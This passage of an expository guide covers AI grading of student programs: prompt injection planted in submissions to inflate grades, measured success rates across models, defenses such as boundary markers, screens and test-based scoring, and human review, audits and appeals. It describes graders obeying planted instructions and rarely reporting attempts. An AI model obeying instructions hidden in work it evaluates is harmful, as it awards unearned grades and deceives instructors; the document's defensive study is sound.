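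A single official run has drawbacks. Chiang and colleagues point out that students tend to object when the official grade is lower than the one they got in practice. Unlimited practice also lets students learn what the model consistently scores highly, and neither a single official run nor an average of several runs corrects for that.

### Instructions inside the submission

Prompt injection is text inside a submission that a model grader treats as an instruction instead of as work to grade. This is possible because the model receives the teacher's instructions, the rubric and the student's work as one stream of text. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of grading on two computer science exams, cites research showing that models give all instructions equal weight unless their training includes an explicit order of priority. Models also rarely point out conflicts between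 instructions.

Planted instructions can raise grades substantially when a grader has no protection. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade 100 ninth-grade essays from a trial of Estonia's national exam, both with and without a planted instruction. The instruction raised grades by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and the largest gain was 16.

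That was essay grading, where no test can show that the model's grade is wrong. But Sahoo and colleagues found that planted text also led several models to pass failing programs.

Larger and newer models have been harder to manipulate. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton School report, analyzed about 40,000 gradings of student and professional papers. Simple instructions planted in the papers raised the grades from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Most conditions had little or no effect on these models, though Gemini's grades for longer papers rose by more than 10 points in some. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gave manipulated papers nearly 20 points more on average.

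Companies have released stronger models since then, and simple attempts probably work even less often on them. But a course with hundreds of submissions has a financial reason to choose a small model. The researchers also warn that more sophisticated attempts might have larger effects.

### Cases in real courses

In the Taiwanese course, 47% of the students surveyed said they had tried to manipulate the grader on at least one assignment. The rate was 51% among students of electrical engineering and computer science and 27% among liberal arts students. The instructors hadn't banned such attempts, because they considered the weakness of such graders an important topic in a course on generative AI.

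Some attempts to manipulate the grader worked every time. When Chiang and colleagues regraded one manipulated essay 20 times, it got 94 points on a 10-point scale in every run. Other attempts were erratic, such as one that averaged 3.6 points with grades ranging from 0 to 10. Erratic attempts are much more likely to succeed if students can keep their best result from several runs. A manipulation that works one time in three has an 87% chance of working at least once in five runs. Counting only a single run therefore limits this kind of gaming too.

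*Hacking LLMs* is an instructor's account of a course called Tools in Data Science. Students wrote a program that used a language model to analyze data, and the instructor told them to convince another model that their program and its output were good. Fewer than 20 students explicitly tried to influence the grader. In the same course, according to *A Post-mortem Of Hacking Automated Project Evaluation*, one submitted program tampered with the stored marks, and the instructor lost more than a day rerunning all the evaluations.

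Neither course shows how common gaming is where it is forbidden, because one permitted it, the other invited it, and both taught students about language models. No one appears to have published a count of attempts in an ordinary programming course.

### Marking the submission as data

The most direct defense is to tell the model which part of its input is the student's work. The system that Hajizada and colleagues built for their machine-learning course first removes invisible characters from the submission. It then places the text between boundary markers and disables any copies of those markers in it, so that a submission can't fake the end of the student's section. The model has to answer in a fixed format, and the software forces any score outside the permitted range back into it.

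One test of a model grader used three deliberately weak answers and six manipulated versions of each. GPT-4.1 never gave a manipulated version a higher grade than the original. GPT-4.1 mini gave an average of one extra point out of 10 on one question and nothing extra on the other two. On one of those two, the manipulated versions lost an average of 0.83 points out of 8, apparently because some of the planted text drew attention to the answer's faults.

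GPT-4.1 also inflated the Estonian essays. The contrast suggests that the protection helped, but doesn't prove it, because the tasks and planted instructions were different and Hajizada and colleagues had no unprotected version for comparison. The GPT-4.1 mini result also shows the limit of controlling the score range, which would have stopped a 94 out of 10 but can't detect that a 5 should have been a 4.

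A simpler version of this defense adds a warning to the grading prompt, telling the model to treat the student's text as work to be graded and ignore any instructions in it. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings at Michigan State University. They used 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, all of which called for written answers rather than code.

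The warnings changed honest students' grades by less than 1% on average, but most of the five models were still vulnerable to manipulation. The next table gives the share of manipulated answers that still got a higher grade, averaged over the kinds of manipulation in the study. The last column shows the results for the best screening tool in the study.

| Grader | With protective instructions | With the best screen |
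|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 12% |

These percentages count any increase, however small, so they may include some random variation between runs. Even so, a course shouldn't rely on a warning alone. Chiang and colleagues also strengthened their prompts after the first wave of manipulation, and students said the grader was still easy to fool.

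### Screening for planted instructions

A screen is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads each submission before the grader does and holds back any that seem to contain instructions. The best one in the Michigan State study, PIGuard, caught between 78% and 94% of manipulated answers, depending on the kind of manipulation. At least 98.5% of the answers it flagged were manipulated. Another screen caught 96% of one kind but less than 7% of each of the others, so a screen that catches familiar kinds of manipulation may still miss new ones.

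The last column of the table is somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues gave every flagged answer the grade it had received before anyone manipulated it. A real course has no such grade, so somebody has to remove the planted text and have the rest graded again.

Instructors cannot rely on a model grader to report attempted manipulation. In the Wharton experiments, the three larger models usually resisted manipulation but mentioned the attempt in only 1.4% of trials. Wanjura and colleagues therefore recommend having another model review the grading transcripts when the stakes are high.

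The instructors in Taiwan later had GPT-4 check submissions and their evaluations. It flagged about 44% of students on one assignment, and 44% of students had reported manipulating that assignment. The matching totals are encouraging, but they don't show that GPT-4 flagged the right students.

Another approach is to regrade work with suspiciously high scores. The instructor in *Hacking LLMs* regraded programs with perfect or nearly perfect scores, using prompts that told the model to resist persuasion. One manipulated program still got full marks. When the instructor told the model to be harsh, the same program got a zero, which the instructor thought it "definitely didn't deserve." A course that changes its prompt to resist manipulation should therefore test the new prompt on honest work, including good work.

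### Limiting what the model can award

No warning or screen catches everything, so the number of points a manipulated model controls also matters. Grading correctness and documentation separately can reduce that number. Software removes the comments and other documentation from a copy of the program, and the model judges correctness from that copy. In a separate request, the model sees the comments and grades only the documentation. Judging correctness from the stripped copy removes much, but not all, of the text that could mislead the model about correctness.

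Letting tests decide correctness is safer still, because nothing the student writes around the code changes the test results. The faulty `largest` function from the first section deserves two points out of ten and needs five to pass. If the model decides all ten points, a successful manipulation can turn the fail into full marks. If tests decide the six points for correctness, the program gets none of them, and a manipulated model can give it at most four. That grade would still be two points too high, but the student wouldn't pass.

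This protection depends on the weights. If the rubric gave four points for correctness and six for style and documentation, the points the model awards could be enough for the program to pass. A course can prevent this by requiring a minimum score on the tests.

Running student programs is also risky, as the tampering in the data science course shows. The programs need to run in an isolated environment with no access to the marks, the hidden tests or other students' files.

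For the parts that tests can't grade, staff can compare grades from two models. A large difference is a reason to look at the submission, but it doesn't prove manipulation, since models often disagree about honest work.

### False accusations

If few students cheat, many of the submissions flagged by even an accurate screen can be honest. The published figures for PIGuard imply that it flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. Suppose a course with 1,000 students has ten assignments, and 100 of the 10,000 submissions contain planted instructions. The screen would catch between 78 and 94 of those and flag about 40 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged submissions would be honest. If 44% of submissions were manipulated, as on the Taiwanese assignment, fewer than 1% of the flags would be wrong.

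The rate of false alarms could be higher for code. Some programs legitimately contain instructions to a language model, and every student in the data science course had to write such a program. A student in a security course may quote a planted instruction to explain it. Programmers also write comments to each other that are phrased as commands, such as "do not change this value". Staff should test a screen on old submissions to their own assignments before they use it.

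Even when a submission does contain suspicious text, there may be an innocent explanation. Računalniške novice, a Slovenian technology site, reports on a professor who hid text in an exam to catch students who relied on AI. The students it caught failed that part of the exam. Two accepted the professor's offer of an appeal, and one succeeded after explaining that her screen's dark mode had made the text visible and she had taken it for part of the instructions. The professor was trying to detect AI use, not manipulation of a grader, but a check for planted instructions has the same limit, because finding the text doesn't establish why it is there.

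A flag should therefore send the work to a person instead of lowering the grade automatically. Staff can also remove the suspicious text and grade the rest, so that an innocent student doesn't have to wait for an investigation to end before getting a mark.

### When gaming is misconduct

Students can game a grader without cheating. A student who writes fuller comments because the grader rewards them is responding to the rubric, and one who uses all five permitted attempts is following the rules. If these students get grades they don't deserve, instructors should change the rules or the grader. Submitting a program that only returns the expected answers to known tests is more questionable, because the student is presenting it as a solution when it isn't one.

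Putting instructions for the grader in a submission is the clearest case of misconduct, since their only purpose is to get a grade the work hasn't earned. A failed attempt has the same purpose, so whether the grade changed should affect the penalty more than the decision about whether it was misconduct.

Some cases are borderline. One student in the data science course included a long argument for the program's quality. The instructor thought it was closer to marketing than hacking, and couldn't tell whether the high score came from good code or from the argument. A design report is supposed to argue for the student's choices, but it becomes an attempt to game the grader when it tells the grader what grade to award instead of giving it reasons it can check.

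General misconduct rules probably already cover clear cases of gaming a model grader. The University of Sheffield's *Academic misconduct policy* forbids using "unauthorised materials or methods to complete assignments or exams," and its penalties depend on severity, earlier offenses and any mitigating circumstances. The University of Westminster's *Handbook of Academic Regulations 2026* (2026) allows staff to investigate an allegation even after the work has a final mark, so they can still pursue manipulation that a check finds late.

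A general rule leaves students to guess what counts as unauthorized, especially when one teacher invites manipulation as an exercise and another punishes it. Chiang and colleagues advise teachers to set explicit rules. They didn't lower any marks after their check because they hadn't told students that the check would be part of the grading.

A course's rules should bar students from including text meant to make the grader ignore the rubric or award a particular grade, with an exception for prompts that the assignment requires. The rules should say whether students may test the grader for weaknesses and where to report what they find. They should also say how many times students may submit, which run counts, whether the course screens for planted instructions, and what happens to flagged work. Staff don't need to publish every detail of the screen, but keeping the grading prompt secret is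 a weak defense. The instructor in *Hacking LLMs* concluded that students would get hold of it anyway.

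## What human review catches and what it misses

Human reviewers correct a wrong grade only if they notice it and are willing to overrule the model. Whether they do depends on which programs they look at, how much time they have, and whether they see the model's grade before forming their own opinion. Where the law requires human oversight, a course can formally meet the requirement and still let most wrong grades through.

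Staff can review model grades in four ways. They can approve every grade before release, or grade every program themselves before looking at the model's grade. To save time, they can instead check only the grades that a rule flags as doubtful, or audit a random sample. The table compares the four for a class of 300, assuming that grading one program by hand takes six minutes.

| Design | Staff time | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
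|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every grade | 7 to 23 hours | Faults that show in the code or in the model's reasons | Wrong grades that look plausible |
| Grade first, then compare | Over 30 hours | Mistakes that only the person or only the model makes | Mistakes that both make |
| Check flagged grades (15% of the class) | 4.5 hours | Mistakes that trigger a flag | Mistakes that the model makes confidently and consistently |
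| Audit a random 10% | 3 hours | Any kind of mistake in the sampled programs | About nine in ten of the individual mistakes |

The range in the first row comes from the time savings that researchers measured for two tools, GreAIter and TA Buddy, both described below.

### The pull of a suggested grade

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has seen, regardless of who or what supplied it. A reviewer who would have given a program an 8 may give it a 6 after seeing a suggested score of 5.

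The best experiment on how well people review suggested grades used school exercises, not code. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The exercise had either four right answers and deserved an 8, or one right answer and deserved a 2, so the suggestion was always 3 points off. About half the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the grade, and the rest read that an AI system had. Each teacher then chose a grade. The table shows how far those grades were, on average, from the deserved one.

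| Exercise | Grade labeled as a colleague's | Grade labeled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved 8, suggested 5 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Deserved 2, suggested 5 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The AI label made a statistically significant difference only when the suggested grade was too harsh. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%.

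The suggested grade may have mattered more than the label. Teachers could work out the right grade from the list, yet roughly half to two-thirds of the original 3-point error remained. But every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error was due to anchoring. Some teachers may have disagreed about what the answers were worth.

It isn't clear how well this carries over to programming. The label had little effect on teachers of science, mathematics and computing, though the comparisons between groups of teachers are uncertain. If the result does carry over, review protects students less against overly harsh grades from a model than against those from a human colleague.

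Confidence labels and explanations can weaken review further. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people made less effort when the AI's prediction looked confident, yet they also gave the predictions too little weight. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right.

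### Approving suggested grades for code

Nobody appears to have repeated the Greek experiment with deliberately wrong grades for programs, but several groups have compared assistants' work on code with and without a model.

The closest comparison is in *Design and Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Grading Tool for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Nagakalyani and Chaudhary, 2025). The tool, TA Buddy, suggests a rating for each rubric criterion, and a teaching assistant accepts or overrules it. Grading with the tool took 24% less time than manual grading, and the two methods' grades agreed 90% of the time. The suggestions therefore didn't change most grades, but the agreement figure doesn't show which grades were right when they differed.

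*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) also found a time saving compared with Gradescope, a widely used grading platform, for handwritten work in an introductory programming course with 166 students and four assistants.

Feedback trials at the National University of Singapore had less encouraging results. In *Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback*, Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues (2025) report that some teaching assistants relied too much on the model's comments and failed to correct its mistakes. AICET, the university's educational technology center, reports in *Codaveri AI-Assisted Feedback* that assistants took significantly longer when the AI gave feedback in a Socratic style than when they had no AI support. It also reports precision of 87% for its AI agent and 88% for human assistants. A reviewer about as accurate as the model can improve its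 work only where the two make different mistakes.

Human reviewers sometimes change a model's grades. In *PyEvalAI* (2025), tutors checked a model's grades for 277 notebook exercises, kept 65.7% of the scores and changed the rest. But the tutors were checking the grades to measure the model's accuracy, and teaching assistants with a deadline may be less thorough.

### GreAIter and its false alarms

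Review is easier when the grader has a narrow question to answer. Grandel, Schmidt and Leach (2025) tried this approach in three courses at Vanderbilt University with a tool called GreAIter, which they describe in *Applying Large Language Models to Enhance the Assessment of Java Programming Assignments*. For each rubric item, GPT-4 copies the relevant part of the student's program and marks the item correct or incorrect. A grader then checks the items marked incorrect, with the relevant code alongside. Graders had about 7 lines to read per program instead of 106.

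GreAIter made 22,175 judgments and flagged 1,364 mistakes, of which 972 were real. A grader who approved every flag would have taken marks off correct work the other 392 times. Grading with the tool took about 87 seconds per program, 76% less than the 360 or so seconds that two researchers needed when they graded a sample by hand. In the introductory course, the tool saved 52%.

Grandel and colleagues report that GreAIter missed no mistakes, but their method made a perfect score likely. Their benchmark was the original graders' marks, corrected wherever GreAIter had found a mistake the graders had overlooked, so a mistake that both overlooked counted as correct code. The result does show that GreAIter found every mistake the graders had found.

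Graders in the introductory course missed 519 of the 805 mistakes in the corrected record. Most of the missed mistakes concerned missing or unhelpful comments, and only 25 concerned whether the program worked. Even so, the number missed is a strong reason to give graders a second reader of some kind, particularly since Messer and colleagues found that human graders of Java programs agreed poorly with one another.

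In a sample of 40 submissions with 30 known mistakes, two other models, Claude Opus and Mistral Large 2, each missed five when given the same prompts. A grader who reads only the items a model flags would not see the five it missed.

Human graders also missed some false alarms, which students quickly reported because they wanted better grades. Students have no such incentive to report a mistake that everyone missed, so complaints correct false alarms much more often than missed mistakes.

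### Grading before seeing the model's grade

A person who grades first can't be anchored by the model's grade. Course staff then compare the two grades and recheck any large difference. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) recommends using GPT this way, as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies.

Comparing a person's grades with a model's can reveal mistakes that only one of them makes. Suppose each overlooks 20 of 100 faults. If their oversights are unrelated, they will both miss only about 4 of the same faults. If they find the same faults hard to see, they could miss the same 20, and their matching grades would make the result look reliable.

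In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a trial of a tool called FeedbackWriter, assistants said that the AI's suggestions caught student mistakes they had overlooked. When they disagreed with the AI, they rechecked their own judgment against the passages it had highlighted. They also noticed that the AI tended to be stricter than they were, so someone resolving a disagreement shouldn't assume that the grader who found more faults is right.

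The disadvantage is that staff still have to do all the grading. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026), eleven assistants in a machine-learning course at Princeton graded each answer and then, for a random selection of answers, saw an AI-drafted comment to the student. With a draft, they were 10.8 percentage points more likely to give feedback, but they spent about 10.6 seconds longer on the feedback stage. Mahinpei and colleagues didn't study whether the drafts led assistants to correct their grades.

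For a large class, having staff grade every program first is therefore most practical for a final project or an exam, where a wrong grade does the most damage. For weekly exercises, staff usually have to choose which programs to review.

### A random audit

In a random audit, staff pick some programs by chance, grade them without seeing the model's grades, and compare. If $k$ of $N$ grades are badly wrong and staff check $n$ of them, the chance that the sample contains none of the wrong ones is

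$$P(\text{none found}) = \binom{N-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The numerator counts the samples that avoid every wrong grade, and the denominator counts all possible samples. With 6 wrong grades among 300 and a sample of 30, the result is 0.53, so the audit is slightly more likely than not to miss all 6.

| Programs checked | Chance of finding none of the six | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
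| 30 | 53% | 0.6 |
| 60 | 26% | 1.2 |
| 117 | 5% | 2.3 |
| 150 | 1.5% | 3 |

Staff would have to check 117 programs, more than a third of the class, for a 95% chance of finding even one of the six. Finding no badly wrong grades in a sample of 30 is also weak evidence about the rest of the class. If 27 of the 300 grades were badly wrong, a sample of 30 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

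A small audit does little to protect individual students, but it can reveal a common problem. If a model misreads a popular solution that 60 students used, a sample of 30 will almost certainly include some of them. Staff can then correct the rubric and regrade everyone. Even one wrong grade in the sample is a reason to look for other programs with the same feature.

### Sending doubtful grades to a person

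Referral uses staff time on the grades most likely to be wrong. A study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gives some support for dividing the work this way. It found that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists learn to use the predictions better, it is best to give cases to either a person or the AI alone, and rarely to a person with AI help.

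Which errors human review catches depends on how cases are chosen for it. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting answers that the AI gives full credit and having people grade mainly the partly correct or ambiguous ones. This saves time, but it misses the error if the model gives broken work full marks.

A master's thesis from the University of Liège shows how badly that can fail with a weak model. In *Can Large Language Models accelerate the correction of student code?*, Coco (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, on an introductory C course. One proposal was for the model to identify fully correct programs so that staff would inspect only the others. Human graders had given full marks to 52 of 170 projects and taken marks off the other 118.

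With one prompt, the model called 163 of the projects fully correct, including 112 of the 118 flawed ones. Staff who inspected only the rest would have checked seven projects and found six of the flawed ones. With another prompt, they would have checked 79 projects and found 57 of the flawed ones. That is about half the work of inspecting every project, but it misses about half the flawed ones. When the model had to give points for each criterion instead, it gave 22 out of 22 to a project that had earned 10.

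The thesis's grading experiments compared the model's marks with human marks and didn't time any graders, despite its title. Coco also trained the model to find and fix errors, hoping to direct graders to them, but after the first round of training it often rewrote the whole program, which didn't show graders which line was wrong. Current models are far better at recognizing broken code, so the numbers are out of date. Still, instructors who want to accept the model's full marks automatically should run the same test on their own past submissions.

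Three other rules rely less on the model's own verdict.

One rule is to send a program to a human reviewer when the tests and the model disagree. This catches programs that the model passes but the tests fail, and faulty tests that fail correct programs. In the Codio study, the model and the autograder disagreed on 4% of individual checks, so the workload should be manageable if the checks are specific. The rule misses faults that the tests don't cover and the model doesn't notice.

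When Grandel and colleagues ran GreAIter six times on 20 submissions, every disagreement between runs involved a false alarm. Rerunning a grader may therefore be an easy way to find unjustified deductions, though it doesn't help with mistakes the model makes every time.

**Small errors matter most when the grade is near the pass mark.** In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's marks for handwritten university exams correlated with a human grader's at 0.97 but were 0.68 marks higher on average. A difference that small could change the result only for students close to a grade boundary. The share of wrongful fails that review catches depends on how wide a band of grades is checked. In the earlier example, the student deserves 52, the pass mark is 50, and the grader's random errors have a standard deviation of 5. Checking every grade within 5 points of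 the pass mark would catch about 77% of this student's wrongful fails, and widening the band to 10 points would catch about 98%.

However, the band depends on the grade the model gave, not the grade the program deserves, so a program that deserves 20 but gets 80 falls far outside it.

The next table applies all three rules to six invented errors in a class of 300, with a band from 45 to 55.

| What went wrong | Deserved | Awarded | Rule that catches it |
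|---|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks a crash that the tests reveal | 20 | 75 | Tests and model disagree |
| The model overlooks the documentation in one run of three | 85 | 60 | Repeated runs differ |
| The model gives an unfinished program too much partial credit | 30 | 52 | Near the pass mark |
| `largest` starts from 0, the tests use only positive numbers, and the model misses the fault | 20 | 80 | None |
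| The model marks down a sound but unusual design in every run | 85 | 60 | None |
| The program uses a forbidden method, and neither the tests nor the model detect it | 40 | 90 | None |

The even split between caught and missed errors is only an assumption, but in each of the last three rows, nothing about the grade looks doubtful. A random audit has a small chance of finding these errors. Suppose the rules refer 45 of the 300 programs and staff correct the first three errors. If staff then audit 30 of the remaining 255 programs, they will still miss all three of the other errors about 69% of the time. For the faulty `largest`, better tests would help more than a larger audit.

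Referral also leaves people with the hardest cases. In *Closing the Loop*, Phung, Brooks and Choi (2025) let programming students ask an instructor for help when an AI hint wasn't good enough. Students rated 22% of 673 hints as unhelpful, and about half of the instructors' replies to the requests they received were wrong or insufficient. The study covered hints rather than grades, but people grading referred programs probably face the same difficulty. Staff need more than the usual six minutes for a referred program, and should run it as well as read it.

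### Asking students about their code

Reviewers can correct the grade for a program without learning whether the student wrote it or understands it. This problem was behind much of the debate over homework in autumn 2026. Greenwood reports that Borcherds, the Berkeley mathematician who stopped grading homework for correctness, argues that such grading encourages students to use AI and penalizes honest ones. He concedes that giving credit for completion is "not a very good system." In a Cornell study of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in the United States, 37% said they used generative AI at least monthly and 9% said they had used it to cheat. The 9% figure is probably too low, since students were reporting their own cheating.

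If homework no longer counts, a model's grading errors on it do less harm, but the course needs another way to measure what students can do, such as oral questioning. Greenwood describes how Phil Gressman, a mathematics professor at the University of Pennsylvania, replaced a written final exam with individual oral exams in 2020 and found that follow-up questions gave him a better sense of whether students understood the concepts.

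An examiner can ask a student to predict a program's output, explain a choice or make a small change. A student who submitted the faulty `largest` could be asked what it returns for −7, −2, −5 and then asked to repair it. Someone who quickly repairs it understands the code, even if an AI system wrote the original, so the answers are good evidence of understanding but weak evidence of authorship. A student can also forget the details of a program they wrote three weeks ago, so a poor answer doesn't prove misconduct.

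Language models can help prepare the questions. *TAMIGO* (Anishka, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on GPT-3.5 for a distributed systems course at an Indian university, with 411 students and 15 teaching assistants. The assistants questioned students at different times, and a fixed list of questions could have leaked, so the system generated new ones. Each student received two questions and typed the answers within five minutes, with a camera on and the screen shared. The system compared the answers with reference answers and drafted feedback, which the assistants used for grading.

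The system's questions were correct more often than its feedback on students' answers. Researchers who checked a sample judged 90% of the questions correct on one assignment and 100% on the next, while the share of feedback they judged correct fell from 73% to 55%. The drop came after the developers changed the prompt to ask specifically for errors and omissions, and GPT-3.5 began to report errors in correct answers. The system's summaries of the code were accurate 98% of the time, but only 68% of its feedback on the code followed the rubric.

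Anishka and colleagues didn't measure grading time or how often assistants corrected the false feedback. Some assistants said the system reduced their workload, while others said it made the work more complex. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, but it still makes sense to have a model suggest questions and a person judge the answers, because the person can easily discard a bad question.

The main drawback of oral questioning is the staff time it takes. Questioning 300 students for ten minutes each takes 50 hours, or 100 with a second examiner, compared with 30 hours to grade all their programs by hand. Questioning a random 30 students takes only five hours but, like the audit, can miss rare cases. If six students in the class can't explain their programs, there is a 53% chance that none of them is in the sample. Random questioning may still deter students from submitting code they don't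 understand, provided they don't know in advance who will be questioned.

Oral questioning can also be unfair to anxious students, who may understand the program but freeze in front of an examiner, and to students working in a second language, who may need longer to explain it. The examiner also knows who the student is, which brings back a source of bias that anonymous grading removes. Typed answers, as in the Indian course, remove the pressure of speaking, but students still face a time limit and a camera. Courses can reduce these problems by holding a practice session, using the same scoring guide for everyone, and letting students run and edit the program instead of only talking about it. If a student does badly, a second conversation or a short supervised programming task is fairer than an immediate deduction.

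## Disclosure, appeals and legal responsibility for grades

A student writes a correct version of `largest`. A model grader takes off all six points for correctness because the function would crash on an empty list, and a teaching assistant approves the grade along with 80 others. The student gets four out of ten, one point short of a pass, and appeals.

The assignment rules out empty lists, so the appeal should succeed, but that depends on what records the course has kept. To decide it fairly, staff need:

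- the assignment and rubric as they stood on the due date, which show that only non-empty lists count
- the test inputs and the program's outputs, which show that the program worked
- the model's version, the full prompt and the unedited output, which show that the deduction came from a requirement nobody had set
- the reviewer's decision, with a name, a time and any changes, which helps show whether a person considered the deduction
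- a fresh judgment by someone who didn't approve the first grade and who grades the program before seeing it

Running the model again is no substitute for that last item, because many of its errors recur on every run.

The choice of rubric can change a grade substantially. Abualkishik, Turaev and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating ChatGPT for Grading Programming Assignments*, had GPT-4o grade a textbook's own solution to an exercise on Fibonacci numbers. The solution got 8 out of 8 for completeness and correctness, but 3 out of 8 under a rubric for error handling and data structures. One deduction was for using simple variables instead of a structure such as a list, although the exercise told students to use those variables. Students need to see the rubric to contest a deduction like that.

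If an appeal succeeds, staff should look for the same deduction in other students' grades. Otherwise, only those who complain get their points back. Students can't ask for the model's output if they don't know a model was involved, so a course should tell them before the due date what the model does, whether a person checks every grade, and how to appeal.

### Why a model's reasons may not explain its grade

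A model's written justification belongs in the record, but it may not show how the model reached the grade. An explanation written after the score, for example, can't have influenced it. Abualkishik and colleagues suggest having the model write its reasoning before the grade, which would make the grading easier to audit. Even then, the reasoning may leave out something that affected the grade, such as a comment calling the programmer a beginner, as in Moon and colleagues' experiment.

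Human graders also rationalize their decisions, but an appeal panel can question them about what happened. Asking a model later why it gave a grade only produces new text. It is better to check each claim in the original explanation. In the example, the function does crash on an empty list, but the assignment shows that the crash doesn't matter.

### What students think of model grading

Abualkishik and colleagues also surveyed students whose code GPT-4o had graded. In their study, GPT-4o graded 534 Python, C++ and Java assignments from courses at three institutions, three times each, with the same rubric as the faculty. Its average grades correlated with the faculty's at 0.90 to 0.92 but were lower by 2.0 points out of 100 in Python, 5.3 in C++ and 4.0 in Java. Individual gaps were often larger. In C++, about 95% of the model's grades were between 18 points below the faculty's and 8 points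 above.

The three attempts agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of at least 0.948. However, they took place in the same chat thread, so the first grade may have influenced the later ones.

In the survey, 158 volunteers answered anonymously on five-point scales. They rated the grading first without knowing who or what had done it, then again after being told it was ChatGPT. For example, "How fair do you think the grading was?" became "How fair do you think ChatGPT's grading was?" The average ratings rose on all seven questions, including those on fairness and trust.

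This is weaker evidence than it seems. The published test statistics match a comparison of the seven question averages, not of 158 students' individual answers, so they don't show how many students changed their minds. Abualkishik and colleagues consider the change too small to matter much in practice. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without learning about ChatGPT. In their written answers, several students preferred human graders, whom they expected to be more lenient with partly correct or unconventional programs. Many wanted an instructor to review the model's grades.

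*LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025) describes a much larger survey, of more than 6,000 students, about feedback in general. Students valued AI feedback for being immediate, understandable and objective, but trusted human feedback more. Gordon and Walker also cite a 2024 study in which students tended to rate AI feedback higher if they mistakenly thought a person had written it. Telling students that a grader is an AI may therefore lower their opinion of it, contrary to the result for ChatGPT.

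Survey wording matters too. According to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should be able to use AI in marking. But that question doesn't specify the kind of marking or whether a person would be involved.

### What students could gain

GPT-4o took 15 to 20 seconds to grade each assignment and cost less than five cents per assignment, while Abualkishik and colleagues estimate that grading by hand takes five to ten minutes. For all 534 assignments, that is about 2.5 hours with GPT-4o and at least 45 hours by hand. The 2.5-hour figure covers one attempt per assignment, not three, and leaves out the time instructors spent reviewing the results.

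Faster grading can also allow fuller feedback. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) calculates that an instructor who gives 200 words of feedback on each of 50 1,500-word essays has to read and write a total of 85,000 words for a single assignment. Instructors with that much work may write very little about each program, whereas a model can comment on every item in the rubric. Copeland objects that students come to university partly for their instructors' expertise, and they lose some of it if the instructor barely contributes to the feedback.

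A model can also spare students from inconsistent human graders. At King's College London, human graders gave the same program marks ranging from D to A+. A student with a harsh grader can rarely prove that someone else would have given a higher mark. When a model grades, staff can keep the prompt and every output, and check whether classmates lost points for the same thing. If they keep these records, an appeal against a model's grade may be easier to decide than one against a grade from an assistant who left no notes.

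### Academic judgment in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Advance HE's *Governance News Alert* reports that the OIA received 4,234 complaints in 2025 and that 20% of the complaints it closed had a favorable outcome for the student. But the Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from considering any part of a complaint that concerns "matters of academic judgment," which normally include marks.

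In October 2026, Jim Dickinson argued in the Wonkhe article that universities could lose this protection if software does the marking. His argument rests on the OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)*, under which an academic judgment must concern a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential." A judgment doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. The OIA can still examine the facts of a case, the fairness of the procedure and any evidence of bias. Who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. If no expert formed an opinion of the work, the university arguably has no academic judgment to protect.

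Dickinson answers the defence that a member of staff approved the mark by arguing that approving a suggested mark can take little thought. Dickinson cites a paper in which Ofqual, which regulates school qualifications in England, points out that AI saves no time if a person properly reviews every response. The less time staff spend on each program, the harder it is to claim that they judged it. Ofqual (2026) also states that using AI as the sole means of deciding a mark breaks its regulations, but those regulations don't cover university degrees.

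Universities have a better reply for some programming work, where an academic chooses the tests, writes the rubric and decides how many points to deduct for each fault, so expert judgment goes into the grade before any software runs. This is fairly convincing for unit tests, which apply the academic's decisions exactly, but less so for a model whose interpretation of "clear code" can differ from the academic's.

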